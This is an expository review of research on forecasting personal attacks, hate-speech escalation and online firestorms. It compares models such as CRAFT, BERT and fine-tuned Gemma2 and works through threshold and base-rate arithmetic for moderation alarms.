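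The model is therefore closer to a detector, and its 0.89 isn't comparable with the results for DESSERT or DRAGNET++. Alharthi and colleagues also conclude that what people post matters more than who they are, because account details such as follower count predicted nothing on their own (*R²* of 0.00). But they were comparing account details with information from the replies, which isn't a fair test. They had also picked all the accounts as likely targets, so these may have differed less from one another than accounts in general do. The researchers themselves say that a poster's prominence, and whether their followers tend to post hate, could still matter.

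A fair version of the experiment would keep only the draft's text and the account's details and history. The model would probably score far lower, because a post's toxicity only weakly predicts the toxicity of its replies. It might still help people who often get abuse, because they could compare several drafts of the same message.

### After somebody answers hate speech

When a post is hateful from the start, readers have to decide whether to answer it. Such answers are called *counterspeech*. Yu and colleagues, whose 2023 study of replies to hate speech provided one way to label a conversation's outcome, wanted to forecast how uncivil a conversation becomes after a particular answer.

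The measure accounts for civil comments and the number of people writing, so it rates a conversation as better when one user posts six insults while eight others stay polite than when six people post one insult each and nobody else joins in.

*Hate Cannot Drive out Hate* reports that replies to hate speech differed in language depending on whether more or less incivility followed them. But these were average differences between two large groups, and the researchers found it hard to forecast how uncivil a particular conversation would become. This is unsurprising, since the model has to predict the behavior of people who may not have seen the conversation yet.

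#### Whether the hateful poster comes back

In *Echoes of Discord*, an overlapping team (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) then tried the narrower task of predicting what the author of a hateful comment would do after someone replied to it. They collected 5,723 pairs of a hateful comment and a reply from 42 Reddit forums where hate speech is common. The hateful commenter did not return in 33% of the pairs, came back without being hateful in 47%, and came back with more hate in 20%.

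Nearly half of these commenters therefore replied more mildly, which is encouraging. But the researchers left out every reply that nobody followed up, because a thread can end for reasons unrelated to the reply. Only 29% of replies to hateful comments had a follow-up. Some of the excluded replies may have ended the argument, which is often what a moderator wants. Software supplied all the labels. A comment counted as hateful only if three classifiers agreed, and these labels matched the researchers' own reading of 200 comments fairly well (kappa of 0.76).

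Authors were more likely to return when the answer used second-person words, expressed uncertainty, or had a negative or fearful tone, and less likely when its tone was positive. Among those who returned, respectful answers were associated with milder comments, and aggressive answers and exclamations with hateful ones. Second-person words were again a sign that the exchange would continue. Hedging was associated with civility on Wikipedia. Here it was associated with the author's return, but the researchers did not link it to whether the returning author's comment was hateful.

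These findings don't prove that a respectful answer makes anyone calmer. People may answer politely when the original comment is only mildly hateful, and its author may have been likely to calm down anyway. The forecasting results give some reason to suspect this, because adding the answer to the hateful comment improved the forecast only slightly. A version of BERT, an older language model from Google, predicted which of the three outcomes would follow with an F1 of 0.73 from the hateful comment alone, 0.74 from the answer alone, and 0.77 from both. Always guessing the most common outcome gave an F1 of 0.31.

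The 0.77 may be too high. Song and colleagues also built a two-stage system, in which one model predicts whether the author will return and another predicts whether the return will be hateful. The two models had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.82 when tested separately, but the combined system scored only 0.53. The first model had correctly identified 87% of the authors who stayed away, while the combined system identified just 26% of them. This measure, recall, doesn't depend on how common each outcome is, so a different mix of cases can't explain the drop. The separate tests must have been easier in some way, which may also have inflated the 0.77. The average of 0.77 also works out only if the three outcomes count equally, although they were far from equally common in the data.

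A general-purpose language model did much worse. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.33 without further training, hardly better than always guessing the most common outcome, and 0.46 after training on the Reddit data. The model is from 2024, so this result shows little about what current models could do.

The best model also made mistakes when the literal wording was misleading. Among 200 examples that the researchers examined, rhetorical questions accounted for 49% of the errors, negation for 23%, and sarcasm or irony for 17%. For example, "Did you read it?" could be a sincere question or a jab, and the model has to infer which before it can predict how the other person will take it.

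## Updating the forecast after every comment

DRAGNET makes a single forecast for the rest of a thread after 25 replies. Most systems that forecast personal attacks process the conversation again after each comment and update the estimated chance of an attack, without knowing how long the conversation will last.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil describe two ways earlier researchers avoided this uncertainty. Some gave the model every comment up to the attack, which assumes somebody knows when the attack will come. Others used a fixed number of opening comments, such as the two used in the 2018 Wikipedia model. A short window misses later warning signs, and a long one may run past the attack.

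Re-estimating after every comment avoids both problems but produces many estimates for each conversation. Under the usual rule, a single estimate above the threshold counts as an alarm for the whole conversation, so a long, harmless conversation has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one.

### What a model learns from the last moment

The standard datasets record whether a conversation ended in an attack, but not how tense it was after each comment. Most researchers therefore train a model on one example per conversation, containing everything before the final comment. For the Mill Road conversation, that example would combine Ana's complaint, Ben's question and Ana's retort, labeled as leading to an attack. The model would never be trained on Ana's complaint alone, although in use it has to give an estimate after that comment.

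Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, point out that this trains the model to predict whether the *next* comment is an attack, but in use it has to predict whether *any* later comment will be one. Kim and colleagues argue that this biases the model towards immediate tension. Suppose a conversation gets heated at the third comment and ends amicably at the eighth. The model sees it in training only after it has calmed down, so it is never trained to predict at the third comment that the conversation will end well.

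The thresholds that work best suggest that models overestimate the risk at heated moments. Tran and colleagues chose the most accurate threshold for each of 30 trained models, and 28 of the thresholds were above 50%, with an average of 65%. Using 50% for all of them lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. The best thresholds would be somewhat above 50% even with unbiased estimates, because a model that waits can still raise an alarm later but, under the usual rule, can't withdraw one.

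### CRAFT

In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT, the first model that updates its forecast as a conversation develops. They had only a few thousand labelled conversations, too few to train a neural network from scratch. But chatbots of the time already processed conversations one comment at a time and learned from unlabelled text, so the researchers trained CRAFT to write the next comment. They trained one version on a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations and another on over 600,000 from ChangeMyView.

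CRAFT has three parts at this stage. One network reads a comment word by word and compresses it into a list of numbers. Another reads these lists in order and keeps a running summary of the conversation:

*hₙ* = *f*(*hₙ₋₁*, *cₙ*)

where *cₙ* is the list for the *n*th comment and *hₙ* the summary after it. The last part uses the summary to write a reply. When this training is finished, the researchers replace the reply writer with a small network that turns *hₙ* into a probability of an attack, and train the model again on the labelled conversations. When they skipped the reply-writing stage, the model did no better than guessing.

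CRAFT correctly classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% of those from ChangeMyView, compared with 58.9% and 54.4% for predictions based on the 2018 signs in the first two comments. Its false positive rates were 44% and 51%. On Wikipedia, its correct alarms came an average of three comments before the attack, and more than half came at least three hours before it.

To test whether CRAFT uses the order of the comments, the researchers shuffled the ones before each alarm. The alarm disappeared in about a fifth of the Wikipedia conversations and 12% of those from ChangeMyView. When they also shuffled the comments throughout training and testing, accuracy fell to 65% on Wikipedia and 59.5% on ChangeMyView. Order helps, but most of CRAFT's accuracy comes from the content of the comments.

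CRAFT's original score of 66.5% on the Wikipedia set was probably lucky. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard trained the model ten times from different random starting points and got an average of 64.4%, and only their best run matched the original.

### Fine-tuned transformers

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard replaced CRAFT with BERT, which had already learned from a much larger body of general text. BERT is a *transformer*, a type of network in which each word can draw directly on every other word in the input. CRAFT condenses each comment into a list of numbers before relating it to the others, whereas BERT can connect Ana's "You call that a consultation?" directly with the word "consultation" in Ben's comment. BERT can process only 512 words or word fragments at a time, so the researchers trimmed long conversations. Its F1 was 2.1 points higher than CRAFT's on Wikipedia and 1.2 points higher on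 ChangeMyView.

They also trained BERT on unfinished conversations to try to correct the mismatch between training and use. Each conversation supplied up to three examples, ending one, two and three comments before the final comment, all with the same label. Complete examples counted three times as much as partial ones, because the early part of a conversation may contain no sign of an attack.

On Wikipedia this worked as intended. Only 7.5% of the new model's correct alarms came at the last possible moment, compared with 17.5% for ordinary BERT and 20% for CRAFT, though F1 fell slightly. On ChangeMyView, F1 fell by about 7 points. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute this drop to the labels. They ran Detoxify on both sets and found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9% of the ChangeMyView conversations but only 0.1% of the Wikipedia ones. A conversation with a misleading label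 now affected the model up to three times instead of once.

This explanation is plausible, but the 0.1% figure makes the contrast look larger than it is. The Wikipedia conversations had already been filtered with Perspective to remove those with early toxicity, and Detoxify was trained on data released by the company behind Perspective, so the two tools would tend to agree. Researchers have mostly gone back to training models on the comments before the last one.

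### Adding reply links, speakers and votes

CRAFT and BERT process a conversation as one stream of text. *Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Altarawneh, Jenkin and colleagues, 2023) represents it as a graph, much as DRAGNET++ does for hate intensity. The model links each comment to the one it answers, its replies, and other comments by the same person. In the Mill Road example, it would link Ana's retort to Ben's question and her own opening complaint.

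The model builds one graph for the text and another for the speakers. To protect privacy, the numbers representing each speaker start out random, so they mainly serve to identify which comments share an author. For ChangeMyView, the model adds a third graph for comment scores (upvotes minus downvotes).

The graph model beat the best earlier models by 1.5% on Wikipedia and 1.7% on ChangeMyView. These gains are small, and the one on ChangeMyView may not carry over to live use because Reddit scores change as people vote. A score that researchers collected later may include votes from people who had already seen the attack. A successor, *Knowledge-Aware Conversation Derailment Forecasting Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024), adds commonsense knowledge to the graph. Tran and colleagues compared only text-based models, so their results don't show whether graphs would still help a newer language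 model.

### Turning "yes" and "no" into a probability

Newer forecasters use general-purpose language models. Tran and colleagues give the model the conversation so far, tell it to act as a moderator, and ask whether the conversation will derail into a personal attack "now or at any point in the future". The model must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No".

Before it writes a word, a language model gives every possible next word a score. The researchers read off the scores for "Yes" and "No" and convert them into a probability:

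P(attack) = *e*^yes ÷ (*e*^yes + *e*^no)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises as the "Yes" score increases relative to the "No" score. To make the scores useful, the researchers first *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on labelled conversations.

The scores below are invented, but they show how such a model might follow the Mill Road thread.

| Latest comment | "Yes" score | "No" score | Chance of an attack |
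|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's complaint about parking | 1.0 | 2.4 | 20% |
| Ben's question about the consultation | 1.5 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Ana's retort | 2.2 | 1.8 | 60% |

With a threshold of 50%, the forecaster raises an alarm after Ana's retort. At 65%, the average threshold in Tran and colleagues' tests, it raises no alarm and misses the attack.

### Horizon and recovery

Researchers usually report a model's horizon, or how far ahead of an attack it raises an alarm, as an average over all the attacks it forecast correctly. Horizon is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a model that raised an alarm after the first comment of every conversation would have the longest possible horizon and be useless.

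*Forecast recovery* measures whether a model changes its mind when a conversation calms down. Suppose Ben had answered Ana's retort with "Fair enough, forty isn't many. There's another meeting on Thursday," and the estimate had dropped from 60% to 30% before the thread ended. Under the usual rule this is still a false positive. Tran and colleagues count it as a correct recovery. If the estimate had dropped and somebody had then attacked, it would be an incorrect one. Their measure is

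recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) ÷ all conversations

Recovery equals the accuracy of the model's final estimate minus its accuracy under the usual rule. A score of +2 means the model would forecast two more conversations in every hundred correctly if only its last estimate counted. A live system can't rely on the last estimate, since no one can tell in advance which comment will be the last, but recovery matters for any tool that shows people a running estimate.

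### Thirteen models on the same conversations

Until 2025 it was hard to tell which forecaster was best, because some studies tuned the threshold and others didn't, and some assumed that each conversation's length was known in advance. In July 2025 Tran and colleagues tested 13 models under the same rules, training each five times. The table shows eight of them on the larger ChangeMyView set. Horizon is in comments, recovery is in points per 100 conversations, and the other columns are percentages.

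| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3 | 70.1 | 39.5 | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 73.4 | 36.1 | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9 | 73.7 | 36.0 | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 73.2 | 33.2 | 4.0 | +1.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5 | 78.4 | 37.5 | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 76.0 | 34.6 | 4.0 | +2.9 |
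| Gemma2 9B | 71.0 | 76.1 | 34.2 | 3.9 | +1.8 |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are successors to BERT, and the last four rows show language models that generate text. Gemma2 forecast 8 more conversations in every 100 correctly than CRAFT did. It caught fewer attacks, so all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. The last four models are too close to rank, because with about 3,900 test conversations the margin of error on each accuracy figure is more than a percentage point either way.

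Gemma2 also came first on Wikipedia, with 69.2% against CRAFT's 64.8%. It takes about ten hours to fine-tune on the larger ChangeMyView set, compared with half an hour for CRAFT.

CRAFT has a higher recovery score than Gemma2 only because it raised more false alarms that could be withdrawn. It raised about 28 per 100 conversations and withdrew 12 (43%), while Gemma2 raised 17 and withdrew 8 (49%). Both models also wrongly withdrew about 17% of their correct alarms. Mistral withdrew 47% of its false alarms and only 14% of its correct ones, which makes it a good choice for a running estimate.

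#### How much the rest of the conversation matters

Tran and colleagues also tested two of the models with only the latest comment at each step. Accuracy fell slightly, from 71.0% to 68.7% for Gemma2 and from 68.9% to 67.9% for DeBERTa. Recovery fell more, from +1.8 to −4.7 for Gemma2 and from +1.1 to −3.5 for DeBERTa. Without the earlier comments, the models tended to withdraw their warnings after one mild comment, even when an attack was coming.

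The small loss of accuracy is a reason to doubt that these models capture how a quarrel develops. Much of their accuracy on ChangeMyView, where the earlier comments aren't always civil, may come from detecting a single hostile comment.

#### Comparison with people

Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers do the same task as a game, in which they revealed a ChangeMyView conversation one comment at a time and had to raise an alarm before the attack appeared. In their second round, the volunteers were right 70% of the time, about the same as Gemma2, with a margin of error of about nine points either way because the round had 90 judgements. Their false positive rate was 16%, compared with the model's 36% on the same conversations, but they caught only 56% of the attacks. The volunteers' caution led the researchers to design a system that simulates possible replies before it raises an alarm.

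In May 2026 Kim and colleagues still treated Gemma2, a 2024 model, as the best on this benchmark. No one in these studies tested the much larger models now available, so 71% may not be the limit of what AI can do. But if people do no better from the same text, a stronger model may not improve much on that figure without information about the participants.

### Forecasting for a forum with little data

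Most forums don't have thousands of labelled conversations. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, tried to address this by teaching a model to recognise speech acts, which are the actions people perform with their comments, such as agreeing, criticising or apologising. Speech acts carry over between forums better than vocabulary does, because people criticise one another both on GitHub and in political debates, but use different words.

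A language model labelled the sentences in the training conversations using 50 speech acts and an "other" category. Its instructions were to label the meaning a listener would perceive, so a sarcastic "Yeah, you're right" could count as disagreeing and criticising. Its labels for 85 sentences matched human ones moderately well (kappa of 0.53), and much better when the researchers merged the categories into five (0.88). The forecaster, built on RoBERTa, then learned to predict both the speech acts and the outcome. It needs the labels only in training, so running it afterwards takes little computation.

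Yuan and colleagues measured performance with the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score the base rate, which is 50 on the paired sets and about 23 on their GitHub set. The scores below are averages over training sets of different sizes, starting at 300 conversations.

| Training data → test data | RoBERTa alone | With speech acts |
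|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia → Wikipedia | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| ChangeMyView → ChangeMyView | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| GitHub → GitHub | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| Wikipedia → GitHub | 41.6 | 54.2 |

The addition to RoBERTa helped most on GitHub, which had only 538 training conversations. With all 11,802 ChangeMyView training conversations, RoBERTa alone did slightly better, presumably because it could learn the same patterns from the text.

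A model moved to a new forum also needs a new threshold. The models trained on GitHub could still rank ChangeMyView conversations by risk somewhat better than chance. But with the threshold chosen on GitHub, the best model's F1, averaged over derailed and civil conversations, was 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small forum could use a model trained on a larger one, but it would have to label enough of its own conversations to set the threshold.

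These scores average all the estimates in a conversation. On Mill Road, 20%, 35% and 60% would average 38%. Averaging stops one stray high estimate from deciding the result, but the full average is known only when the conversation is over. Under the usual rule, where one high estimate is enough to forecast an attack, the speech-act model came first on some of the sets and second on others. All the models became more accurate as the attack approached, so the earliest forecasts, which leave the most time to act, were the least reliable.

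### Forecasting from a summary

Imran and colleagues, who studied turning points in GitHub discussions, built a forecaster that needs no training. A language model summarises how the discussion is going, then estimates the risk from the summary alone. The team adapted the idea from Hua and colleagues.

The instructions for the summary have seven steps. The model identifies the thread's topic, leaves out technical details, notes what each person wants and how they argue, tracks changes in tone, looks for what triggered the tension, and writes a short account of the whole exchange. One example summary described a dispute about software warnings. One person proposed a fix, others were reluctant, someone sarcastically demanded an apology, and the first person threatened to stop contributing and block people.

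A second prompt has the model estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a conversation with this summary will turn toxic. A moderator can read the summary to see why the estimate is high, which isn't possible with a score alone. But a forecast adds little when an exchange is already as openly hostile as the one in the example.

#### Results on GitHub

Imran and colleagues tested the method on 159 threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, caught 137 of the 159 toxic threads at a threshold of 0.3 and raised 8 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.901. On 308 threads that another team had collected and labelled, 65 of them toxic, the best F1 was 0.797. The table shows how much the result depends on the threshold.

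| Threshold | F1, own threads | F1, outside threads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.614 | 0.382 |
| 0.3 | 0.901 | 0.797 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| 0.7 | 0.491 | 0.516 |

At a threshold of 0.1, Qwen flagged nearly every thread in the first set. At 0.5 it caught only 76 of the toxic ones, so more than 60 of its correct alarms at 0.3 had scores between 0.3 and 0.5. A small change in how the model assigns probabilities could therefore undo most of its success. Meta's Llama 3.3 was less sensitive to the threshold, but its best threshold moved from 0.3 on the first set to 0.5 on the outside threads. The researchers chose these best thresholds using the same threads they tested on, which inflates the results. The 0.797 figure is more reliable because 0.3 had already been Qwen's best threshold on the first set.

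To see which steps matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. F1 fell to 0.831 without tone tracking and to 0.842 without the search for what set off the tension. Removing the steps about intentions or ways of arguing made a smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. Qwen missed 22 toxic threads, and the researchers attributed 10 of those misses to subtle signs such as frustration.

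#### Why 0.90 on GitHub isn't better than 0.72 on ChangeMyView

Gemma2 had an F1 of 0.72 on ChangeMyView, but its task was much harder than that of the GitHub system, which makes one forecast per toxic thread from all the comments before the first toxic one. In live use, nobody knows whether the next comment will be the first toxic one. Running the GitHub system after every comment would give it many more chances to raise a false alarm.

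The choice of threads also made the GitHub test easier. Imran and colleagues had excluded sudden toxicity, so every toxic thread in their own set had at least one turning point a person could see. The non-toxic threads came from the same projects at around the same time, but most are probably ordinary bug reports. On ChangeMyView, the civil conversations are arguments under the same post as an argument that derailed.

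The outside set, which may include sudden toxicity, is a fairer test, but toxic threads are still far more common in it than on GitHub as a whole. Qwen raised about 18 false alarms on the set's 243 non-toxic threads, a false positive rate of 7%. If 8 in every 1,000 threads turn toxic, the system would catch about 7 of them and raise more than 70 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be correct. The system would probably do worse if it forecast after every comment.

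### Checking for pile-ons every five comments

The replies to some hateful posts are more like a crowd turning on somebody than a personal attack between two people. In *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms*, Shala, Mandl and colleagues (2026) tried to give early warning of *firestorms* on Reddit, which are sudden waves of collective outrage.

Every five comments, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads the thread from the beginning. It estimates the share of negative comments, how far people are egging each other on, and how many different users are adding to the conflict. The system raises an alarm when the model detects a current or emerging firestorm and all three estimates reach their thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying 125 combinations on 80 threads, and favoured catching firestorms over avoiding false alarms. They settled on at least 40% negative comments,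 an escalation score of 0.2 and three people adding to the conflict. The Mill Road thread would not set off the alarm because it has only two people and four comments.

On the other 120 threads, the system caught 59 of 60 firestorms and raised false alarms on 13 of 60 calm threads, or 22%. Its correct alarms came after 8.6 comments on average, in threads that typically had well over 100 comments.

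These results look much better than those on ChangeMyView, but the calm and heated threads came from different places. Of the 100 calm threads in the full dataset, 85 came from science forums, and none of the 100 firestorms did. Flagging every thread outside the science forums, regardless of its text, would catch all 100 firestorms with a false positive rate of 15%, which is better than the language model's result on its 120 test threads.

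One person also labelled all the threads and didn't mark where each firestorm began. An alarm after nine comments might therefore predict the outrage or come only when it is already obvious. Testing the system on calm and heated threads from the same forum, with the start of the outrage marked, would answer both questions.

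## Deciding when to raise an alarm

After Ana's retort on Mill Road, the forecaster in the earlier example estimated a 60% chance of an attack. Whether to warn a moderator also depends on how much trouble a false alarm would cause and whether the next comment is likely to make things clearer. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier forecasters merged the estimate and the decision by raising an alarm as soon as the estimate passed a fixed number.

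### The fixed threshold

Researchers usually choose the threshold, *T*, by testing many values on conversations held out of training and picking the one that gives the highest accuracy. Tran and colleagues found that the best value varied between trained models, averaging 65% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so each newly trained model needs its own threshold.

People also reuse thresholds outside the tests that produced them. *Thread With Caution* (2022) describes a browser tool that warned people replying on ChangeMyView whenever CRAFT's estimate passed 0.55. The developers took that value from the 2019 CRAFT paper, which used data where half the conversations derail. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had cautioned there that derailment is rare in practice and requires a stricter threshold.

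Choosing the alarm threshold that gives the highest accuracy treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. Schluger and colleagues warn that people could become afraid to speak if moderators often step in on false alarms. A late alarm, however, leaves no time to help. How much a delay matters depends on the pace of the forum. Of the Wikipedia attacks that CRAFT forecast correctly, 39% came at least 12 hours after the alarm, so a moderator could often have waited for another comment. Under a news story on Twitter, ten replies can arrive in five minutes, so a moderator may have much less time to wait.

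If the costs were known, they would determine the threshold. An alarm is worth raising when the chance of an attack, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *B* the benefit of a correct one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm wastes two minutes and a correct one saves forty, it is 2 ÷ 42, or about 5%. Sending a moderator to look at a thread therefore justifies a much lower threshold than locking the thread does.

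Researchers can also choose a threshold for counting attacks. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, set its detector's threshold so that false alarms and missed attacks were equal in number. The errors then cancel out in the total, but this doesn't help a moderator, who has to deal with individual comments.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that prove right depends on the base rate:

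precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to 10,000 threads, using the 76.1% recall and 34.2% false positive rate that Tran and colleagues measured for Gemma2 on ChangeMyView.

| Share of threads that derail | Attacks | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 3,805 | 1,710 | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 380 | 3,250 | 10.5% |
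| 1 in 100 | 100 | 76 | 3,390 | 2.2% |

If one conversation in a hundred led to an attack, a moderator who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 115 hours to reach 76 attacks, or about an hour and a half per attack.

Gemma2 raises an alarm on 76.1% of the conversations that derail and 34.2% of those that don't, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation will derail by 2.2. If half of all conversations derail, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 2.2 to 1, which is the 69% in the top row. If one in a hundred derails, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 2.2 to 99, so only about 2% of alarms are right. An alarm would have to multiply the odds by 99 for half the alarms to be right at that rate. With the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 34.2% to less than 0.8%.

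Detectors can be precise even when attacks are rare because they score the attack itself. The detector in *Ex Machina* caught 63% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of other comments, so it was about 185 times as likely to flag an attack as a non-attack. Of the comments it flagged, 63% were attacks, even though attacks made up less than 1% of all comments.

A model trained on data where half the conversations derail will tend to overestimate the chance of an attack where derailment is rarer. If its estimates are accurate on such balanced data, the real odds of an attack are its estimated odds multiplied by *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), where *b* is the real base rate. With a base rate of 1%, an estimate of 65% means a real chance of about 1.8%, so a moderator who sees "65%" next to a thread could easily be misled. The estimate would have to reach 99% before an attack was as likely as not.

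### Measured base rates

Most measurements of the rate of abuse count comments, but the forecasters in these tests judge whole conversations. In *Ex Machina*, ten crowd workers labeled each of 37,611 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia talk pages, and a majority saw a personal attack in 0.9% of them.

Reddit's rate is higher, but it covers a broader category of comments. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of the site's most popular communities. They used software tuned to miss almost nothing to flag suspicious comments, then had crowd workers check a sample. They estimated that 6.25% of comments in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020–21 broke norms that nearly all the communities share. Personal attacks were the most common violation, but the norms also cover slurs, pornographic links, inflammatory political claims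 and abuse of moderators. On the news sites that Yue studied, 7.6% of comments were toxic.

Converting a per-comment attack rate into a per-thread rate requires knowing how attacks are spread across threads. If every Wikipedia comment independently had a 0.9% chance of being an attack, 4.4% of five-comment threads and 8.6% of ten-comment threads would contain one. But one insult often leads to another, so attacks are probably concentrated in fewer threads. The large GitHub study counted whole discussions and found about 8 in 1,000 toxic. If Gemma2's error rates were the same on GitHub, its precision would be 1.7%.

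Gemma2's error rates come from ChangeMyView, but none of these figures is that forum's base rate. One in twenty and one in a hundred are both plausible base rates, and a forum would need to count its own derailed threads to know which is closer.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The calculations assume that a forecaster has the same error rates on live threads as on paired data. The false positive rate is probably lower in live use, because many ordinary threads contain only a question and two friendly answers.

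Schluger and colleagues hint at how large the difference might be. Their prototype used CRAFT to rank live conversations from eight Wikipedia talk pages that they chose because conflict was likely, including those for Donald Trump and the Covid-19 pandemic. Only 2 of the 78 conversations in their published ranking scored above 0.55, whereas CRAFT raised an alarm on 44% of the civil conversations in the paired Wikipedia data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since some of the other 76 conversations may have scored higher after an earlier comment, but the gap is wide.

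Incomplete moderation may also make the measured false positive rate too high. Park and colleagues found that moderators removed only about one in twenty violations in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. ChangeMyView's moderators may be more thorough, but they surely missed some attacks. If a forecaster correctly predicted one of those, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm.

At a base rate of one in a hundred, most alarms would be wrong even if the false positive rate fell a lot. With a false positive rate of 10% and the same recall, there would be 990 false alarms in 10,000 threads, and precision would be 7%. With a false positive rate of 5%, there would be 495 false alarms, and precision would be 13%.

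Recall could be lower in live use. Someone whose first comment insults everyone gives no earlier sign in the thread, and both datasets leave out such attacks.

### Nine volunteers and 84 conversations

To learn how people decide when to raise an alarm, Kim and colleagues studied the game in which nine university student volunteers forecast attacks on ChangeMyView one comment at a time. After a warm-up, each student played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. The players learned after each conversation whether they had been right, and compared scores between rounds. Both rounds used the same 84 conversations, but the researchers assigned them to different players the second time. Any improvement therefore came from practice or luck, not from easier conversations.

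| | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, first round | 62.2% | 48.9% | 24.4% |
| Volunteers, second round | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

Gemma2's false positive rate on the same conversations was 36.2%, but it caught more attacks and raised its alarms earlier. The volunteers' percentages are based on small numbers, since each round included 45 judgements of civil conversations, with 11 false alarms in the first round and 7 in the second.

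One possible explanation is that people need more evidence than the model does. Kim and colleagues tested this by checking Gemma2's estimate when the volunteers raised their alarms. It averaged 0.61, compared with 0.72 when the model raised its own, so they concluded that the volunteers were not more cautious in general. But the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the model can raise an alarm only when its estimate is above the threshold, while a volunteer can raise one whatever the estimate is.

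The researchers suggest instead that the volunteers held back when they expected tension to ease. The model's estimate fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the model raises alarms when its estimate is unusually high, and unusually high values tend to be followed by lower ones.

A fairer comparison looks only at the model's false alarms. When a volunteer correctly waited, the estimate then fell 78.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for all the model's false alarms. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the difference is small and there were few cases. The explanation still gave them an idea for a better rule.

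### Waiting when the next reply looks calm

The new rule starts with the same fixed threshold. When Gemma2's estimate passes it, a second language model writes ten different replies that might come next. Gemma2 then estimates the risk again after each one. A simulated reply counts as calm if it would bring the estimate back to the threshold or lower. After comment *k*, the system raises an alarm only if

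P(attack | comments 1 to *k*) > *T* and *c* ≤ *τ*

where *c* is the number of calm replies and *τ* (the Greek letter tau) is the limit that the researchers chose, 7. If eight or more of the ten replies are calm, the system waits for the next real comment and then repeats the whole process.

In the Mill Road example, suppose the threshold is 50% and the estimate after Ana's retort is 60%. If eight of the simulated replies were calm, such as "Fair enough, forty isn't many" or "There's another meeting on Thursday," the system would wait. But Ben's actual reply is the insult, so the system would miss the attack. Waiting always carries this risk because nobody knows whether there will be another comment before the attack.

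Kim and colleagues generated the replies with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which they trained further on ChangeMyView conversations. They published two conversations that show how the rule works and how it fails.

In a thread about the age of Leonardo DiCaprio's girlfriends, one person asked another, "So what is your opinion?", and added a pointed guess at the answer. The estimated risk rose to 0.65, enough for an alarm, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The real reply lowered the estimate to 0.50. The questioner then explained that they had asked sincerely, and the conversation stayed civil. The researchers found that many of the other false alarms avoided also came from the model misreading a comment as hostile.

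In the other thread, about Christianity, one person compared God to a film villain and another complained that this added nothing. The estimate was again 0.65, and nine simulated replies were calm. The real reply restated the argument more politely but ended, "There, that better?" None of the simulated replies was sarcastic. The estimate fell to 0.47, then rose to 0.53, which was too low for an alarm. The next comment broke the forum's rule against hostility.

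Kim and colleagues suggest that simulated replies could also be used to raise an alarm sooner if they point to rapid escalation. Their two examples show that this would be difficult. In both threads, the estimate had been 0.59 one comment earlier, just too low for an alarm, and almost none of the simulated replies were calm. An early alarm would have been right in the thread about Christianity but wrong in the one about DiCaprio.

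### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

The table shows the results on the larger ChangeMyView set, averaged over five training runs.

| Rule | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Wait if more than 7 of 10 simulated replies are calm | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Wait at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Use the average risk after the simulated replies | 70.2% | 76.6% | 36.2% |
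| Higher fixed threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

The waiting rule cut the false positive rate by 7.6 points and recall by 7.7. Accuracy stayed the same because half the test conversations derail, so the two changes cancel out. The remaining correct alarms came almost as early as before, 3.8 comments ahead of the attack instead of 3.9.

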